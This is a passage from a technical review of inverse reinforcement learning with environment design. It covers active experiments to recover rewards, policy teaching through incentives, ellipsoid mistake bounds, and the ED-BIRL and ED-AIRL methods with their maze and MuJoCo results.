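After seven gambles, the interval is 1/128 wide, or about 0.008. The learner can test all 98 remaining states in the same environment because each state has its own value of p and the choice in one state doesn't affect the choices in the others. So about 21 experiments are enough to find the rewards of 100 states to within 0.01. The number of experiments grows with the logarithm of d/ε, where d is the number of states and ε is the precision. Going from 100 states to 10,000 would add only 14 experiments.

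Economists have long used similar techniques to measure preferences. Amin and colleagues note that their version relies only on watching behaviour, without asking questions.

Nobody can build most of these environments, because the learner would have to be able to send the demonstrator from any state to any other with any chosen probability, which Amin and Singh acknowledge is unrealistic. Their result still shows that optimal behaviour contains enough information to recover the reward when the experiments are good enough.

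### Paying the demonstrator

A learner that can't change the environment's dynamics may still be able to change the demonstrator's rewards. In repeated inverse reinforcement learning, the demonstrator has a known task reward and an unknown private reward. Amin and colleagues show that one simple environment is enough if the learner can choose the task rewards. The environment has a reference state with a total reward of 0, and the demonstrator can't leave that state. In every other state, the demonstrator can either stay or move to the reference state.

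Suppose the private reward of some state is −0.3, and the learner knows only that it lies between −1 and 1. With no task reward, the demonstrator leaves, so the private reward is at most 0. With a task reward of 0.5, the demonstrator stays because the total is 0.2, so the private reward is at least −0.5. With a task reward of 0.25, the demonstrator leaves again, so the private reward lies between −0.5 and −0.25. Eight rounds narrow the interval to less than 0.01. The learner can again search all states at once, so eight rounds are enough for any number of states. The learner doesn't need to find the best and worst states first, because the known task rewards provide a scale.

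A close precursor to Amin and Singh's work appeared eight years before it, though they believed that letting the learner choose environments was new to inverse reinforcement learning. *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation* (Zhang and Parkes, 2008) studies how to influence an agent whose reward is unknown. In its main example, a child likes to stop at the park after school, and the parents have a limited budget for encouraging the child to come home. Zhang and Parkes argue that questioning the agent directly would be intrusive and that its answers might be unreliable. They instead propose active indirect elicitation, which means offering the agent incentives and inferring its reward from how it responds.

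The parents start with the reward functions that fit the child's usual behaviour. They pick one as a guess, work out an incentive that would produce the behaviour they want if the guess were right, and offer it. If the child does something else, the guess was wrong. The child's new policy is optimal for the unknown reward plus the known incentive, so it gives more linear inequalities that the unknown reward must satisfy. The parents add these to the old ones and guess again.

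The number of rounds depends on the guesses. Zhang and Parkes (2008), in *Enabling Environment Design via Active Indirect Elicitation*, simplify the problem to producing one particular policy, and propose guessing the centroid, or centre of mass, of the consistent set. Any flat cut through the centroid of a convex body leaves at least 1/e of the volume, or about 37%, on each side. A failed incentive excludes the guess itself, so it removes at least 37% of the remaining volume. The number of rounds is therefore at most

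|S| log(R_max/δ) / log(1/(1 − 1/e)), with δ = ε(1 − γ)/(2γ),

where |S| is the number of states, R_max is the largest possible size of a reward, and ε is the margin by which the incentive should make the target policy better than the alternatives. With 100 states, rewards of at most 1, a margin of 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.9, the limit is about 1,600 rounds.

The simulations needed far fewer rounds. Finding the exact centroid is computationally hard, and even approximating it from random samples takes time that grows with the sixth power of the number of states. The simulations therefore also tested a faster rule, which looks for a guess far from the edges of the consistent set and an incentive that would work by a wide margin if the guess were right. If that incentive fails, the failure rules out a large region around the guess. In a simulated advertising network with up to 100 states,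 this took about 10 rounds on average. In the walking-home problem, with up to 16 states, a similar rule took fewer than 7.

A designer can change parts of an environment other than the payments. The paper on value-based teaching leaves one example, building a door in a wall, to future work, and the paper on environment design sketches how this would work. As long as the designer knows what the change does, the reward is still the only unknown in the inequalities, and the logarithmic limit still holds if the set of rewards under consideration is convex. *A General Approach to Environment Design with One Agent* (Zhang, Chen and Parkes) extends the method to other kinds of decision-maker, including agents that solve linear programs. *Policy Teaching Through Reward Function Learning* (Zhang, Parkes and Chen, 2009) extends policy teaching to cases where the designer sees only part of the agent's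 behaviour.

In this work, unlike in reward recovery, the parents can stop once the child comes home, even if thousands of different rewards would explain why the incentive worked. They also choose incentives they hope will succeed, which may not be the most informative ones. The inequalities are valid only if the child doesn't think ahead about future offers. A child who realises that refusing a small treat leads to a bigger one has a reason to act as if the park were more appealing than it is.

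### When someone else chooses the tasks

A household robot or a self-driving car usually cannot choose its tasks. Amin and colleagues study this case by letting an opponent choose both the environments and the task rewards. In each task, the learner proposes a policy. If its regret is at most ε, the human accepts it. Otherwise the learner has made a mistake, and the human demonstrates the best policy. The goal is to limit the total number of mistakes.

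Their algorithm keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere in the space of private rewards, that always contains the true one. It acts as if the centre c were the true private reward θ. Each policy has a vector x that records the discounted share of time it spends in each state, so its value is the dot product of x with the total reward. Suppose the learner chooses a policy with vector x and the human corrects it with x*. Under the true reward, x* is better by more than ε. Under the learner's estimate, x was at least as good as x*. The task reward is the same in both comparisons, so subtracting one from the other removes it:

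(θ − c) · (x* − x) > ε.

This places the true reward on one side of a plane through the centre of the ellipsoid. The learner discards the other half and draws the smallest ellipsoid around what is left. The new ellipsoid also covers some of the discarded space, so its volume is guaranteed to fall only by a factor of e^(−1/(2(d+1))), where d is the number of unknown rewards. The cuts never remove possible rewards that are within ε/2 of the true one, so the volume can't shrink forever. The number of mistakes is therefore at most

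2d(d + 1) ln(4√d/ε).

With 100 states, one of which is the reference state, d is 99 and each mistake is guaranteed to remove only about 0.5% of the volume. For a tolerance of 0.01, the limit is about 164,000 mistakes. The guarantee is more useful when the reward depends on a few known features, because d is then the number of features. With three features, the limit is under 200.

Amin and colleagues also prove that the number of mistakes must grow with d when an opponent chooses the tasks. The opponent can ask about one state at a time and set the task reward so that staying and leaving look equally good given everything the learner has seen. The learner then has about a 50% chance of being wrong, whatever its method. Repeating this for each state and each further digit of precision forces a number of mistakes proportional to d log(1/ε). When the learner chose the tasks, eight rounds were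 enough for any number of states.

Later work improved the guarantees by studying a more general problem, in which a learner recommends one option from a menu and then sees which one an expert would have chosen. *Contextual Recommendations and Low-Regret Cutting-Plane Algorithms* (Gollapudi, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2021) limits total regret over T rounds to the order of d log T. The method uses the centroid of a slightly enlarged consistent set as its guess, so every error of at least 1/T removes a constant fraction of the volume, as *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (2025) explains. *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization* (Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2026) gives a polynomial-time algorithm whose total regret stays below 13√d for any number of rounds, and no algorithm can improve on the order of √d.

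Their result isn't directly comparable with the limit on mistakes, because it adds up all the regret, including small amounts that a human would have accepted, and measures rewards on a different scale. On that scale, it implies that at most 13√d/ε rounds can have regret above ε. This limit grows more slowly than the ellipsoid's as the number of unknowns increases, but faster as the tolerance shrinks.

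A learner that makes few mistakes may still know little about the reward. If the same task comes up every day, it can keep copying the first demonstration without learning why the human acted that way. Amin and colleagues show that the estimate is guaranteed to be within ε of the true reward once no possible task could cause another mistake, but a learner that doesn't choose its tasks can't make that happen.

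A learner that must keep one environment can still learn by choosing the task rewards. It can set the task reward to exactly cancel its current estimate of the human's private reward. If the estimate were right, the human would then be indifferent between all policies, so any clear preference comes from an error in the estimate. With suitable tasks, the learner can recover the private reward to a precision that depends on how much the vectors x vary across policies. If some combination of rewards has the same total under every policy, as with rewards for weather that nobody can control, the learner can't infer anything about that combination from the human's choices.

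### Choosing from a limited set of environments

Most learners that can choose environments are limited to those that someone can build. For this setting, Amin and Singh propose a greedy rule that picks the environment guaranteed to remove the most volume from the consistent set in the next round. The learner can't predict which policy it will see, so it scores each environment by how much volume the least helpful possible policy would remove.

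Suppose eight equally weighted rewards remain. In one maze, four of them lead to one policy and four to another. In a second maze, seven lead to the same policy and the eighth to a different one. The first maze rules out four rewards whichever policy the agent follows. The second could rule out seven but might rule out only one, so the greedy rule chooses the first. A maze where all eight lead to the same policy scores zero, as maze 1 did earlier for rewards A and B.

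The learner can weight the volume by any prior over reward functions. If it assumes that each square is either a goal or not, it can give weight only to reward functions made of zeros and ones, and the rule then uses counts of the remaining reward functions.

Amin and Singh show that the greedy rule, which plans only one step ahead, is close to the best possible plan because the volume removed is submodular, meaning that it has diminishing returns. An observation that rules out 30 of the possible rewards at the start can rule out at most 30 later, because earlier observations may already have excluded some of them. Without this property, planning one step ahead could go badly, since two environments might be useful only in combination.

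To see how this gives a guarantee, suppose that the best strategy, which may adapt to what it sees, is certain to remove a volume of at least OPT within n experiments. At any point, the greedy learner's gap is the difference between OPT and the volume it has removed so far. Some environment is certain to close at least 1/n of this gap. Otherwise, every environment could produce a policy that closed less than 1/n of it, and by diminishing returns, n such policies together would still fall short of OPT, which contradicts the definition of the best strategy. The greedy rule finds an environment that does at least as well, so after B rounds the gap is at most OPT × e^(−B/n). To match 99% of what the best strategy achieves in 5 experiments, the greedy rule needs at most about 23.

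This guarantee is weaker than it looks when there are many states. If the best strategy halves the range of each of 100 rewards, it leaves only 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the original volume. A learner that has removed 99% of the volume still has 1% left, which is far more. To get within 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the best result, the formula requires about 69 times as many experiments as the best strategy uses.

Volume is also an indirect measure of how much the learner knows about the true reward function. With 100 states, halving the range of one state's reward reduces the volume as much as narrowing every state's range by 0.7%. The set of consistent reward functions can also be long and thin, with very little volume but some members far from the true one. The rule does not account for how much regret the remaining ambiguity could cause.

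The learner can't calculate the greedy choice exactly, because there are too many possible mazes to check and volumes are hard to compute in 100 dimensions. Amin and Singh therefore consider 10 random mazes in each round and estimate the volumes from 1,000 rewards drawn at random from the consistent set. The sampling method, hit-and-run, starts at a point in the set and picks a random line through it. It then jumps to a random point on the part of the line inside the set, and repeats. After enough jumps, it is about equally likely to be anywhere in the set. The learner can then work out which policies the sampled rewards would produce in each maze, and how many of the other samples each policy would rule out. With 1,000 samples, it can't reliably tell apart two mazes that would each leave far less than a thousandth of the volume.

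*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies similar geometry to teaching. The teacher knows the reward and tries to convey it with as little feedback as possible. It first chooses environments greedily so that their inequalities complement each other, then chooses the feedback to give within them. In held-out test environments, the learner's regret was lower than when the teacher spread the same amount of feedback uniformly. The teacher has an easier problem than a learner choosing its own environments, because it can work out in advance which inequalities each environment will reveal and doesn't need to guard against the least helpful outcome.

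### The maze test

Amin and Singh tested the greedy rule on 10-by-10 grids, where the learner can build walls but can't otherwise change how the demonstrator moves. In each of 20 simulations, one random square had a reward of 10, five had 1, and the rest had 0. The discount factor was 0.8. The learner saw the full optimal policy for each maze.

The researchers compared the greedy rule with two rules that ignore earlier observations. One generated mazes by including each possible wall with probability 0.5. The other also used half of the walls on average, but varied their density between rows and columns, which produced a wider range of mazes. The greedy rule chose from mazes generated in this second way, so its advantage over that rule came from which mazes it chose.

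After each round, the learner still had to pick one reward function from the consistent set. To do this, Amin and Singh extended Ng and Russell's linear program. For each square, it finds the smallest margin by which the demonstrator's action beats any alternative in any of the mazes. It then chooses the reward function that maximises the sum of these margins minus a penalty, which is λ times the sum of the rewards' absolute values. The penalty favours reward functions that are zero on most squares.

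The score was the largest error on any square. After 25 rounds, the greedy rule had an average error of 0.27. The better of the two random rules had an average error of 0.97, which the greedy rule had reached after 16 rounds. The random rules seemed to stop improving, possibly because typical random mazes provided no more information. Amin and Singh also tried 100 single mazes with various settings of λ, and the best combination still had an error above 5.

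A learner that measured the largest reward perfectly but missed the five small ones would have an error of 1. On average, the random rules did only slightly better than that, while the greedy rule measured the small rewards with some accuracy. A learner that saw only one maze had an error above 5, so it couldn't estimate even the largest reward well.

The test suits the method in two ways. The inequalities can't determine the scale of the reward, but the linear program maximizes the margins, which pushes the rewards up to the assumed limit of 10, and this is also the true maximum. The true reward is also zero on 94 of the 100 squares, and the penalty favours rewards that are mostly zero. All three rules for choosing mazes shared these advantages, so the comparison between them is fair, but the error may be higher than 0.27 for other kinds of reward. The results were similar for smaller values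 of λ, but once λ reached about 1, the program began to return a reward of zero everywhere.

### What full policies assume

Seeing a full policy means seeing what the demonstrator would do in every state, including states it would never visit by choice. In the maze test, that is 100 actions per round. To collect them, someone would have to place the demonstrator on many different squares in each maze and watch it walk from there. The 21 experiments in the unrestricted case also depend on seeing full policies. A demonstrator that starts in one state and either stays there or takes the gamble reveals only one comparison. At that rate, seven gambles for each of 98 states would take 686 demonstrations, plus those needed to find the best and worst states.

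Partial observations also make the consistent set harder to work with. If the learner sees only one path, a reward is consistent when some optimal policy agrees with the actions along that path. Each way of filling in the unseen actions gives a separate set of inequalities, and the combined set of consistent rewards may not be convex. Amin and Singh also ran the maze test with paths and simplified the problem by filling in the unseen actions arbitrarily. This is easy to compute, but a wrong guess about an unseen action can rule out the true reward.

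Amin and colleagues handle single paths more carefully in their repeated setting. The human watches the learner act, steps in when it takes a clearly bad action, and demonstrates what to do from that state. A demonstration from the beginning might never reach that state. One path can also be unrepresentative when the dynamics are random, so the learner averages a batch of corrections before each cut. The guarantee still holds, but the limit on mistakes now also grows with 1/ε², so halving the tolerance ε roughly quadruples the limit.

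Even with full policies, ruling out a reward function relies on the demonstrator being optimal, and a single mistake can permanently exclude the true reward. Methods that keep a probability for each reward can recover from a mistake, because later demonstrations can outweigh a misleading one. Guarantees are also possible with noisy demonstrations. Villin and colleagues prove limits on how many sampled demonstrations a learner needs for its reward to transfer to any dynamics, and the rate doesn't depend on how many environments the learner can choose from.

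## Choosing the environment where the current estimate may do worst

Amin and Singh's greedy rule treats all ambiguity alike, even though some of it would never cause regret. Kleine Buening and colleagues look for the environment where acting on the current estimate could lose the most reward under the true reward function, and ask for a demonstration there. Their learner keeps a posterior over reward functions and learns from ordinary demonstrations instead of full policies.

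### Maximin Bayesian regret

Suppose the learner plans to follow a policy π in an environment with dynamics T. If the true reward were R, its regret would be

V*(R, T) − V(R, T, π),

where V* is the value of the best policy. The learner doesn't know R, so it averages this regret over its posterior. The average is the Bayesian regret of π in that environment. Some regret may be unavoidable, so the learner finds the policy with the lowest Bayesian regret in each environment. It then picks the environment where this lowest value is highest:

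max over T of min over π of E[V*(R, T) − V(R, T, π)],

where E is the average over the posterior. Kleine Buening and colleagues call this criterion maximin Bayesian regret.

For example, suppose the learner knows that one square has a reward of 1 and all the others have 0. It thinks the rewarded square is either x or y, with equal probability. We ignore discounting to keep the numbers simple.

One candidate environment is a corridor that leads through x and then y. An agent that walks to the end collects the reward in either case, so its regret and the corridor's score are both 0. Another candidate is a fork with x on the left and y on the right, where the agent can't turn back. Going left gives a regret of 0 if the reward is at x and 1 if it is at y, which averages 0.5. Going right or tossing a coin gives the same average. The fork therefore scores 0.5, and the learner chooses it.

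The score falls as the learner finds out more. If the demonstrator is optimal, one demonstration at the fork shows the learner which path is right, and the score drops to 0. If the demonstrator takes the right path only 90% of the time, the learner is 90% sure after one demonstration. An agent that follows the demonstrator then has an average regret of 0.1, so another environment may now have a higher score.

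There is a quicker way to calculate the score. By Ramachandran and Amir's result, the policy with the lowest Bayesian regret is the best policy for the posterior's mean reward R̄. As Kleine Buening and colleagues note in the first version of their paper, from 2022, the score of an environment is therefore

E[V*(R, T)] − V*(R̄, T).

At the fork, an agent that knew the reward would always collect 1. The mean reward is 0.5 on each square, so the best path is worth 0.5, and the difference is again 0.5. This difference is how much the learner would gain, on average, from knowing the reward before acting, which decision theorists call the expected value of perfect information.

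When the rewards are not equally likely, the score depends on both the chance of being wrong and the size of the loss. In a conference talk, Kleine Buening and colleagues give an example with a discount factor of 0.9. One reward has a probability of 0.7 and a goal six moves away, and the other has a probability of 0.3 and a goal twelve moves away. The best policy goes to the likelier goal and gets nothing if the other reward is true. The score is 0.3 × 0.9¹², or about 0.085 (the slide prints 0.06).

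A positive score means that no single policy is optimal for all the rewards the learner considers possible. The demonstrator's best behaviour must then depend on which reward is true, so watching it can be informative. But the score measures the value of knowing the reward completely, and one demonstration may reveal much less. Suppose the right branch of a fork is worth 1 under every reward, while the left branch has a 1% chance of being worth 100 and is otherwise worth nothing. Going right has an average regret of 0.01 × 99, or 0.99, and going left has the same. This fork scores higher than the one with x and y, although there is a 99% chance that an optimal demonstrator will go right and barely change the learner's beliefs. Choosing it makes sense if missing the 100 would be a serious loss, but not if the aim is to learn as much as possible from each demonstration.

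### What a score of zero guarantees

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that if every candidate environment scores zero, the posterior's mean reward leads to an optimal policy in all of them. Regret is never negative, so a policy with zero average regret has zero regret for every reward that still has some probability. If the prior didn't exclude the true reward, it is one of these rewards, and the policy is optimal for it too.

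This guarantee covers behaviour in the candidate environments, not the reward itself. If the only candidates were corridors through x and y, every score would be zero before the first demonstration, so the learner could stop without finding out which square has the reward. That would be harmless in the corridors, but an agent using the mean reward at a fork would choose the wrong path half the time.

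The score may also never reach zero, because no demonstration from a Boltzmann demonstrator rules out a reward completely. For a finite set of rewards, the same reasoning gives a weaker guarantee when the scores are small. If the highest score is ε and the true reward has a posterior probability of p, the regret in any candidate environment is at most ε/p. For example, if the highest score is 0.01 and the true reward has a probability of 10%, the regret is at most 0.1. The learner can calculate ε but not p. Villin and colleagues also point out that the method has no theoretical guarantee, so there is no known limit on how many demonstrations it might need.

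### Regret or uncertainty

The learner could instead try to reduce its uncertainty about the reward, measured by the entropy of the posterior. Lopes and colleagues used entropy in 2009 to choose the states in which to question a demonstrator. Kleine Buening and colleagues object that this can waste demonstrations on parts of the reward that don't affect behaviour. Suppose the learner isn't sure whether each step through a swamp has a reward of −2 or −3, but in every candidate environment the best route goes around the swamp in either case. Settling the question would reduce the entropy without improving any policy, so the regret rule gives it no weight.

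The benefit of targeting regret depends on the problem. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares rules for choosing where to question a demonstrator in gridworlds. In a 10-by-10 grid where the agent could start in only two squares, a rule that targeted regret reached zero regret by step 50, while one that targeted the entropy of the reward did worse. In an 8-by-8 grid where the agent could start anywhere, the two rules performed similarly on both measures. This makes sense because an agent that can start anywhere needs to know more of the reward to act well.

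The regret rule also tends to avoid environments that the demonstrator can't solve. If walls block every goal, no policy can do better than any other, so the regret is close to zero. A rule that minimised total reward would choose these mazes. However, an unsolvable maze can still be informative. Villin and colleagues found that an entropy-regularised demonstrator who can't reach any goal moves at random, which shows that the squares within reach are all equally rewarding.

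### ED-BIRL and the search for environments

ED-BIRL (environment design for Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning) combines the regret rule with Bayesian inference. The learner samples rewards from the prior in the first round and from the posterior in later rounds, using a random walk like Ramachandran and Amir's for the posterior. It treats the sampled rewards as equally likely and uses them to find the environment with the highest score. The random walk can also estimate the demonstrator's β, so β needn't be known in advance.

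The hard part is finding the environment with the highest score. One of the paper's experiments has 50 states, and the learner can choose among 15 sets of transition probabilities for each one. That makes 15⁵⁰ possible environments, or about 6 × 10⁵⁸, far too many to check one by one.

When the learner can choose the transitions in each state independently, as it can here, Kleine Buening and colleagues use extended value iteration. Ordinary value iteration finds the value of each state by repeatedly updating it from the values of the states that the agent can reach next. The extended version keeps one table of values for each sampled reward and one for the mean reward, and also updates the environment as it goes. In state s, it picks the transitions T_s that maximise

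E[max over a of T_s,a · V_R] − max over b of T_s,b · V_R̄,

where T_s,a lists the probabilities of each next state after action a, and V_R and V_R̄ are the tables for a sampled reward and for the mean reward. The first term is the average value of the next state for agents that know the reward. The second is the value for an agent that relies on the mean. After choosing the transitions, the algorithm updates the values for s in every table and moves to the next state. It repeats this until the values settle. Each pass checks only 50 × 15 = 750 options.

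The result is only an approximation, because the best choice for one state can be bad for the environment as a whole. For example, the algorithm might rearrange a side room so that the best route inside it differs greatly from one sampled reward to another. If this also makes the room less valuable than the main hall under every reward, the demonstrator will never enter it, and the demonstration won't show which route they would have taken.

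The learner has to test environments individually if it can't choose transitions state by state, or if it has only a simulator for each environment and no explicit transition probabilities. In each environment, it trains one policy on its best guess of the reward and another on each alternative reward. It then measures how much worse the best-guess policy does under each alternative than the policy trained on that alternative, and adds up the differences. The learner chooses the environment with the largest total. To save time, it can test a random subset of the environments in each round.

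### The lava maze

Kleine Buening and colleagues first tested ED-BIRL on the maze with three goal squares and several strips of lava. The learner could add, remove or move obstacles, but not move the goals or the lava. It chose three mazes, one after another, and saw two demonstrations in each. For comparison, the researchers ran the same Bayesian inference on demonstrations from one fixed maze and from random mazes in which each square had a 30% chance of containing an obstacle.

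After three rounds, ED-BIRL had found all three goals and nearly all the lava. The fixed maze revealed only the nearest goal, in the top right corner. The random mazes also failed to reveal all the goals. Some were unsolvable, and in others the top right goal was still the easiest for the demonstrator to reach.

The regret rule did better because it builds on what the learner already knows. After the first round, the mean reward is high at the top right goal, but the sampled rewards still differ on the squares the demonstrator hasn't visited. If the learner blocks the way to the known goal, an agent that relies on the mean reward has no clear destination, while many of the sampled rewards are high at some other square. Such a maze gets a high score, and the demonstrator has to walk to a goal the learner doesn't know about yet.

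The researchers repeated the test with vertical strips of lava, which made it harder to build mazes that would bring the demonstrator to the right-hand side. ED-BIRL again found all three goals in three rounds. Its estimates for the lower lava region were imprecise, but that region mattered less for performance, according to the 2022 version of the paper. On the same layout, random selection hadn't found all three goals after eight rounds, even though the researchers had kept obstacles away from the starting corner so that the demonstrator couldn't be trapped.

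The lava-maze results show the estimated rewards from individual runs as colours on the grid, so they illustrate how the method works but not how reliably. Another experiment used randomly generated environments and averaged the results over five problems. The learner chose among the 15⁵⁰ environments described above and saw one demonstration per round for ten rounds. The researchers then trained policies on its estimated reward in 500 other environments. The candidate and test environments were all variations on one base environment, made by moving at most a quarter of the probability after any action to different next states.

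Throughout the ten rounds, policies trained on ED-BIRL's estimate lost less reward than policies trained on estimates from random environments or from the base environment alone. All three methods lost more reward as the test environments became more different from the base. ED-BIRL did slightly better even in the base environment, where the base-only method had received all its demonstrations. Varied environments can therefore make each demonstration more useful, even if the learner never has to act anywhere new.

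### ED-AIRL for larger problems

ED-BIRL works only for small problems, because exploring the posterior takes too much computation when the state space is continuous or very large. For larger problems, Kleine Buening and colleagues use adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), a maximum-entropy method that Fu and colleagues introduced in 2018.

AIRL trains a policy and a classifier against each other. The policy generates behaviour, and the classifier tries to tell it apart from the demonstrations. For a move from state s to state s′ by action a, the classifier's estimated probability that the move came from the demonstrator is

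D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s)), with f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

Here g and h are neural networks. The policy receives a higher reward when the classifier mistakes its moves for the demonstrator's. If training succeeds, the policy behaves just like the demonstrator, the classifier can only guess, and D is 1/2 everywhere. Then exp(f) equals π(a | s), and therefore

g(s) = log π(a | s) + h(s) − γh(s′).

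When each action has only one outcome, this is Cao and colleagues' formula for the rewards that fit an entropy-regularised demonstrator, with α = 1 and h in place of v. The network g is the estimated reward, and h accounts for the demonstrator's value function.

The value function depends on the environment, but the reward doesn't. AIRL-ME, the version for multiple environments, therefore trains a separate policy and h for each environment, but one g for all of them. A mistaken g might fit the demonstrations in one environment with a suitable h, but it is less likely to fit those in every environment. The reward g depends only on the state, because an action can have different effects in different environments, so AIRL-ME can't represent a demonstrator who cares about the actions themselves.

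The regret rule uses a posterior over rewards, but AIRL produces only one estimate. ED-AIRL therefore runs ordinary AIRL separately on the demonstrations from each environment and treats the resulting rewards R₁, …, R_k as equally likely. Its best guess is the AIRL-ME estimate from all the demonstrations. It then chooses the environment where a policy trained on the best guess has the highest average regret under R₁, …, R_k. Because AIRL can return rewards on different scales, ED-AIRL rescales each estimate using its minimum and maximum before comparing them.

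This substitute is much cruder than a posterior. The separate estimates differ because each environment revealed different things, but they can still share a mistake. If the demonstrator never approached a certain goal in any of the chosen environments, all the estimates may undervalue it, and the regret calculation won't detect the error. The guarantee for a score of zero also no longer holds, because the best guess isn't the mean of the separate estimates.

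In the second round, the learner has seen only one environment, so its best guess and its single separate estimate come from two training runs on the same demonstrations and differ only by chance. Kleine Buening and colleagues use the absolute loss in this round, which at least lets the learner discard environments that reveal nothing.

### The continuous-control results

The researchers tested ED-AIRL in a continuous maze and on four robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo. In the maze, an agent earns a point for each target it collects and receives a small penalty for moving. Hopper has one leg, HalfCheetah is a flat two-legged runner, Swimmer is a snake-like robot, and Ant has four legs. For each task, they made 20 candidate environments and 10 separate test environments by adding walls to the maze or changing gravity and the robots' bodies.

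Each method received 50 demonstrations in total. ED-AIRL chose ten environments for the maze task, with five demonstrations in each, and five environments for each robot, with ten demonstrations in each. The first was always the unmodified base environment. The comparison methods were:

- **DR-AIRL:** AIRL-ME with randomly chosen environments after the first.
- **AIRL:** all 50 demonstrations in the base environment.
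- **RIME:** an imitation method that trains a single robust policy on demonstrations from several randomly chosen environments.
- **GAIL:** an imitation method that also uses a classifier, trained here in the base environment.
- **Behavioural cloning (BC):** ordinary supervised learning of the demonstrated actions, also in the base environment.

For the first three methods, the researchers trained a new policy on the learned reward in each environment. For the imitation methods, they had to use the policy already learned. On the scale below, 0 is a random policy's performance and 100 is the demonstrator's. The figures are means and standard errors over five runs for the maze and ten for the robots.

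| Task and environments | ED-AIRL | DR-AIRL | AIRL | RIME | GAIL | BC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, candidates | 68 ± 4 | 52 ± 7 | 33 ± 9 | −105 ± 12 | 20 ± 5 | 11 ± 0 |
| Maze, test | 71 ± 2 | 53 ± 12 | 52 ± 7 | −52 ± 3 | 17 ± 1 | 22 ± 0 |
| Hopper, candidates | 63 ± 7 | 59 ± 6 | 38 ± 3 | 61 ± 1 | 40 ± 2 | 32 ± 1 |
| Hopper, test | 52 ± 4 | 56 ± 4 | 34 ± 4 | 53 ± 2 | 34 ± 1 | 27 ± 1 |
| HalfCheetah, candidates | 40 ± 11 | 40 ± 13 | 29 ± 9 | −21 ± 8 | −12 ± 2 | −23 ± 1 |
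| HalfCheetah, test | 35 ± 13 | 40 ± 11 | 16 ± 7 | −11 ± 9 | −6 ± 1 | −14 ± 1 |
| Swimmer, candidates | 80 ± 19 | 45 ± 4 | 40 ± 9 | −5 ± 1 | 111 ± 0 | 124 ± 1 |
| Swimmer, test | 69 ± 12 | 53 ± 5 | 44 ± 8 | −4 ± 1 | 110 ± 1 | 130 ± 1 |
| Ant, candidates | −71 ± 3 | −73 ± 3 | −73 ± 3 | −43 ± 9 | 69 ± 3 | 62 ± 1 |
| Ant, test | −86 ± 5 | −95 ± 3 | −97 ± 5 | −45 ± 8 | 75 ± 4 | 69 ± 1 |

The scores for behavioural cloning on Hopper come from the paper's appendix. The main table lists them as −12 and −6, which is probably a copying error because GAIL has the same scores on HalfCheetah.

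ED-AIRL did clearly better than single-environment AIRL in the maze and on Hopper. More demonstrations in the base maze hardly improved AIRL's score on the candidate mazes, while ED-AIRL's score rose steadily with the number of demonstrations until it levelled off at about 65 after 25 demonstrations in five mazes.

The learned rewards help explain this. In the base maze, the demonstrator collected the right-hand target, then the middle one, then the left. AIRL learned a reward for collecting them in that order, although the order doesn't matter. If a wall blocks the right-hand target, this reward can penalise the agent for collecting the others. ED-AIRL learned from demonstrations in mazes with different walls, and its reward didn't favour any order.

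The evidence that the regret rule beats random selection is weaker. ED-AIRL averaged higher in the maze and on Swimmer, but random selection matched it on the HalfCheetah candidates and was slightly ahead on the HalfCheetah and Hopper test sets. Assuming independent runs, none of ED-AIRL's leads over random selection exceeds two standard errors of the difference. So most of the clear improvement over AIRL could come from having several environments, however the learner chooses them. Villin and colleagues later found that a rule based on curvature transferred better to unseen dynamics than the regret rule.

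The regret rule's choices in the maze were sensible, though. In all five runs, it avoided a maze very similar to the base maze and two that revealed little or nothing, including one where the agent couldn't move. Random selection has no way to avoid these. ED-AIRL also had fewer very bad results, scoring 52 at the 25th percentile of the test mazes, compared with 30 for random selection. On Hopper's test set, however, random selection was ahead on this measure too, by 37 to 31.

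On Swimmer and Ant, plain imitation worked best. The movements that GAIL and behavioural cloning copied in the base environment still worked after the changes to gravity and the robot's body, so the learner gained nothing by inferring a reward and training again. Scores above 100 are possible because the researchers trained the demonstrators for a fixed number of iterations, which doesn't guarantee optimal behaviour. On Ant, all the policies trained on learned rewards did worse than random behaviour. AIRL was already known to fail on the standard version of Ant, and the researchers kept that version to see whether more environments would help.

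A low score for a reward-learning method doesn't always mean the reward is wrong. The researchers trained every new policy for a fixed number of steps, so some policies may have had a good reward but too little time to learn from it.

### Computing time and unstable estimates

ED-AIRL saves demonstrations but requires a lot of computation. To score one environment after k rounds, the learner trains k policies on the separate estimates and one on the best guess, so the total number of policies grows with the square of the number of rounds. In the maze experiment, the learner scored 10 environments before each of its nine choices after the first, which meant training 10 × (2 + 3 + … + 10) = 540 policies just to choose the environments. Each robot task had five candidates per round and five rounds, and needed 70. A full run on one of the robots took between half a day and a day on one machine.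 Scoring fewer candidates reduces the total in proportion, but may miss the best environment.

The other difficulty is that AIRL doesn't reliably return the same reward from the same data. Kleine Buening and colleagues found AIRL and other maximum-entropy methods unstable in their experiments. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that the choice of reinforcement learning algorithm inside AIRL is partly responsible, because variance in training affects how stably AIRL recovers a reward. This instability makes ED-AIRL's final estimate less accurate and also distorts its choice of environments. If two estimates differ only because of chance in training, the regret rule treats the difference as real uncertainty and may use demonstrations to resolve it.

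Kleine Buening and colleagues reduced the problem by collecting several demonstrations in each environment and averaging the estimates from the last ten rounds of training. For future work, they suggest modelling the reward as a Gaussian process, which gives a measure of uncertainty along with each estimate.

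## Choosing the environment expected to give the most information

Bajgar and colleagues score an environment by how much the learner can expect to find out from the next demonstration there. They borrow this score from Bayesian experimental design, the branch of statistics concerned with choosing which measurements to take. The regret rule, by contrast, scores an environment by the value of knowing the reward completely, even if one demonstration there would reveal very little.

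### Expected information gain

Suppose the true reward is R and the learner sees a demonstration τ in environment ξ. The demonstration helped if it raised the probability of R, and log P(R | τ, ξ) − log P(R) measures by how much. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, and doubling the probability of the true reward is worth one bit. The learner knows neither R nor τ in advance, so it averages over both. It draws R from its current posterior, and τ from what a demonstrator with that reward would do in ξ. The average is the expected information gain:

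EIG(ξ) = E[log P(R | τ, ξ) − log P(R)].

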